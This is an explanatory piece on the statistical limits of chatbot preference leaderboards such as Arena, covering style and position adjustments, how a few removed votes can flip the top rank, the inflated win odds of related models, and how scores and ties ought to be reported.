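Adjusting for a feature is easier to defend when the feature has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. The operators found that these votes favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added both features to the Bradley–Terry model to absorb their effects. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer more accurate, so subtracting that advantage can't remove real quality.

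Style adjustment also doesn't correct for false statements, because the statistical model has no variable for whether an answer is true. If the polished answer with a pH of 8 beats the plain one with 6.98, the adjustment may reduce the credit for its numbered steps, but the vote still counts as a win for the wrong answer. When a short, confident, wrong answer beats a long, correct one, the adjustment can even increase the credit for the win, because the wrong answer won despite being shorter.

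The adjustment accounts only for measured features. Citations also influence researchers' votes, but the four features used in 2024 included neither citations nor assertive tone. Arena later extended the method to emoji and positive sentiment, again warning that a positive tone may correlate with quality.

### How few votes can change the top

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on a handful of votes. They estimated how much each vote affects the score gap between two models, removed the votes that most strongly supported the current order, and refitted the scores. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

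Both were upsets in which one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4. Upsets have a large influence on the fitted scores. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of winning, a loss leaves it 0.9 wins below its predicted total, while a win puts it only 0.1 above.

| Votes | Who judged | Removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
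|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Automated grader | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Automated grader | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 had such close scores that the votes couldn't reliably establish which was better, and a reader who saw only their ranks would not know that. The result doesn't mean that two votes made the whole ranking wrong.

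Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly stable with an automated grader. MT-Bench includes only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain much of its stability.

### Closely related models

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score per chatbot is enough. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, however similar or different the chatbots are. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that this assumption fails for closely related chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes with a clear winner, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

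To measure the effect across 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap by a factor k that depends on how closely two models are related:

log-odds that A wins = k × (A's strength − B's strength)

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises the win rate for a 100-point lead from 64% to 69%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, though less precisely. The 1.37 figure is the least certain because it is based on only 17 pairs of models and falls to 1.21 if the analysis includes ties.

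This is probably because two nearly identical chatbots differ in only a few details, so voters who notice those details mostly agree about which answer is better. Two unrelated chatbots differ in many ways, so the choice depends more on taste. Related models that differ in version or size also tie more often, in 43 to 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Similarity of wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similarity of meaning did. A more decisive vote is not necessarily more accurate, because the deciding detail may be the layout rather than a fact.

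Correcting for related models barely changes the overall ranking. In the main set of votes, no model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions would give the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. Votes against other chatbots would leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the company collected.

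### Ranking models and judging single answers

A method can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one answer, because a ranking averages over many votes. Chou and colleagues had four PhD students judge 516 of the comparisons in VisionArena, then ranked the models separately by the students' choices and by the public's votes. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. Yet on a sample of 100 comparisons, members of the public and experts agreed 72% of the time when ties were excluded and 56% when they were counted. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 77% and 59%.

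With 17 models and 516 comparisons, each model appeared in about 60 of the experts' judgments, which let many individual disagreements cancel out. The models also ranged from the best of 2024 to small open ones, so their rough order was easy to recover, but two leading chatbots would be much harder to rank.

Averaging can hide a bad method. Suppose raters never check facts and always choose the neater answer. If stronger chatbots also tend to write neater answers, these raters will rank the chatbots roughly correctly. But they will choose the wrong answer whenever the neater one contains the error, which is when a reader most needs help. A high correlation with a trusted ranking is therefore weak evidence that a rater or automated grader can spot mistakes.

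The same caution applies to someone who uses a ranking to choose a chatbot. Even if every vote were correct, a 100-point lead would mean that the lower-ranked chatbot gave the better answer to 36% of the questions. A reader can't tell from the ranking whether a particular question is one of those.

### What a published comparison should report

Each score and each rank needs a confidence interval. Arena publishes a rank spread, which is the best and worst place a model could have given all the models' score intervals. Suppose A's interval runs from 1,492 to 1,508, B's from 1,489 to 1,501 and C's from 1,465 to 1,475. A and B could each be first or second, so they are tied, and C is third. These intervals account for random error but not for voters' shared preference for polished answers. They can also be too narrow if one person casts many votes. Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check for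 this because Compar:IA's data don't identify users.

If the ranking includes a style adjustment, the unadjusted version should appear beside it, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. A large difference between a chatbot's two ranks shows that its position depends on how much style should count, but it doesn't show which rank is right.

Accuracy should be reported separately, for example as the share of answers in which a domain expert confirmed a critical error. The Allen Institute study showed that an overall preference can be a poor substitute for a separate judgment of one dimension. Chou and colleagues likewise stress that VisionArena measures preference, not factual accuracy, and should complement tests with known answers.

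The report should also describe what the raters knew about the subject, how much time they had and whether they could look things up. Labels can mislead readers about the raters' expertise. In the name of Arena's Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, "Expert" describes the questions, which are the most demanding 5.5% of those users ask. A person who asks a difficult question may be unable to check the answer.

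Finally, readers need to know how often raters declared a tie, what kind of tie it was, and how the ranking counted it. In VisionArena, users called both answers bad in 31% of comparisons on homework problems, compared with 11% for picture descriptions. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a tie between two wrong answers has the same effect on the scores as a tie between two right ones. Two chatbots could therefore share first place for homework help even if users often rejected their answers.
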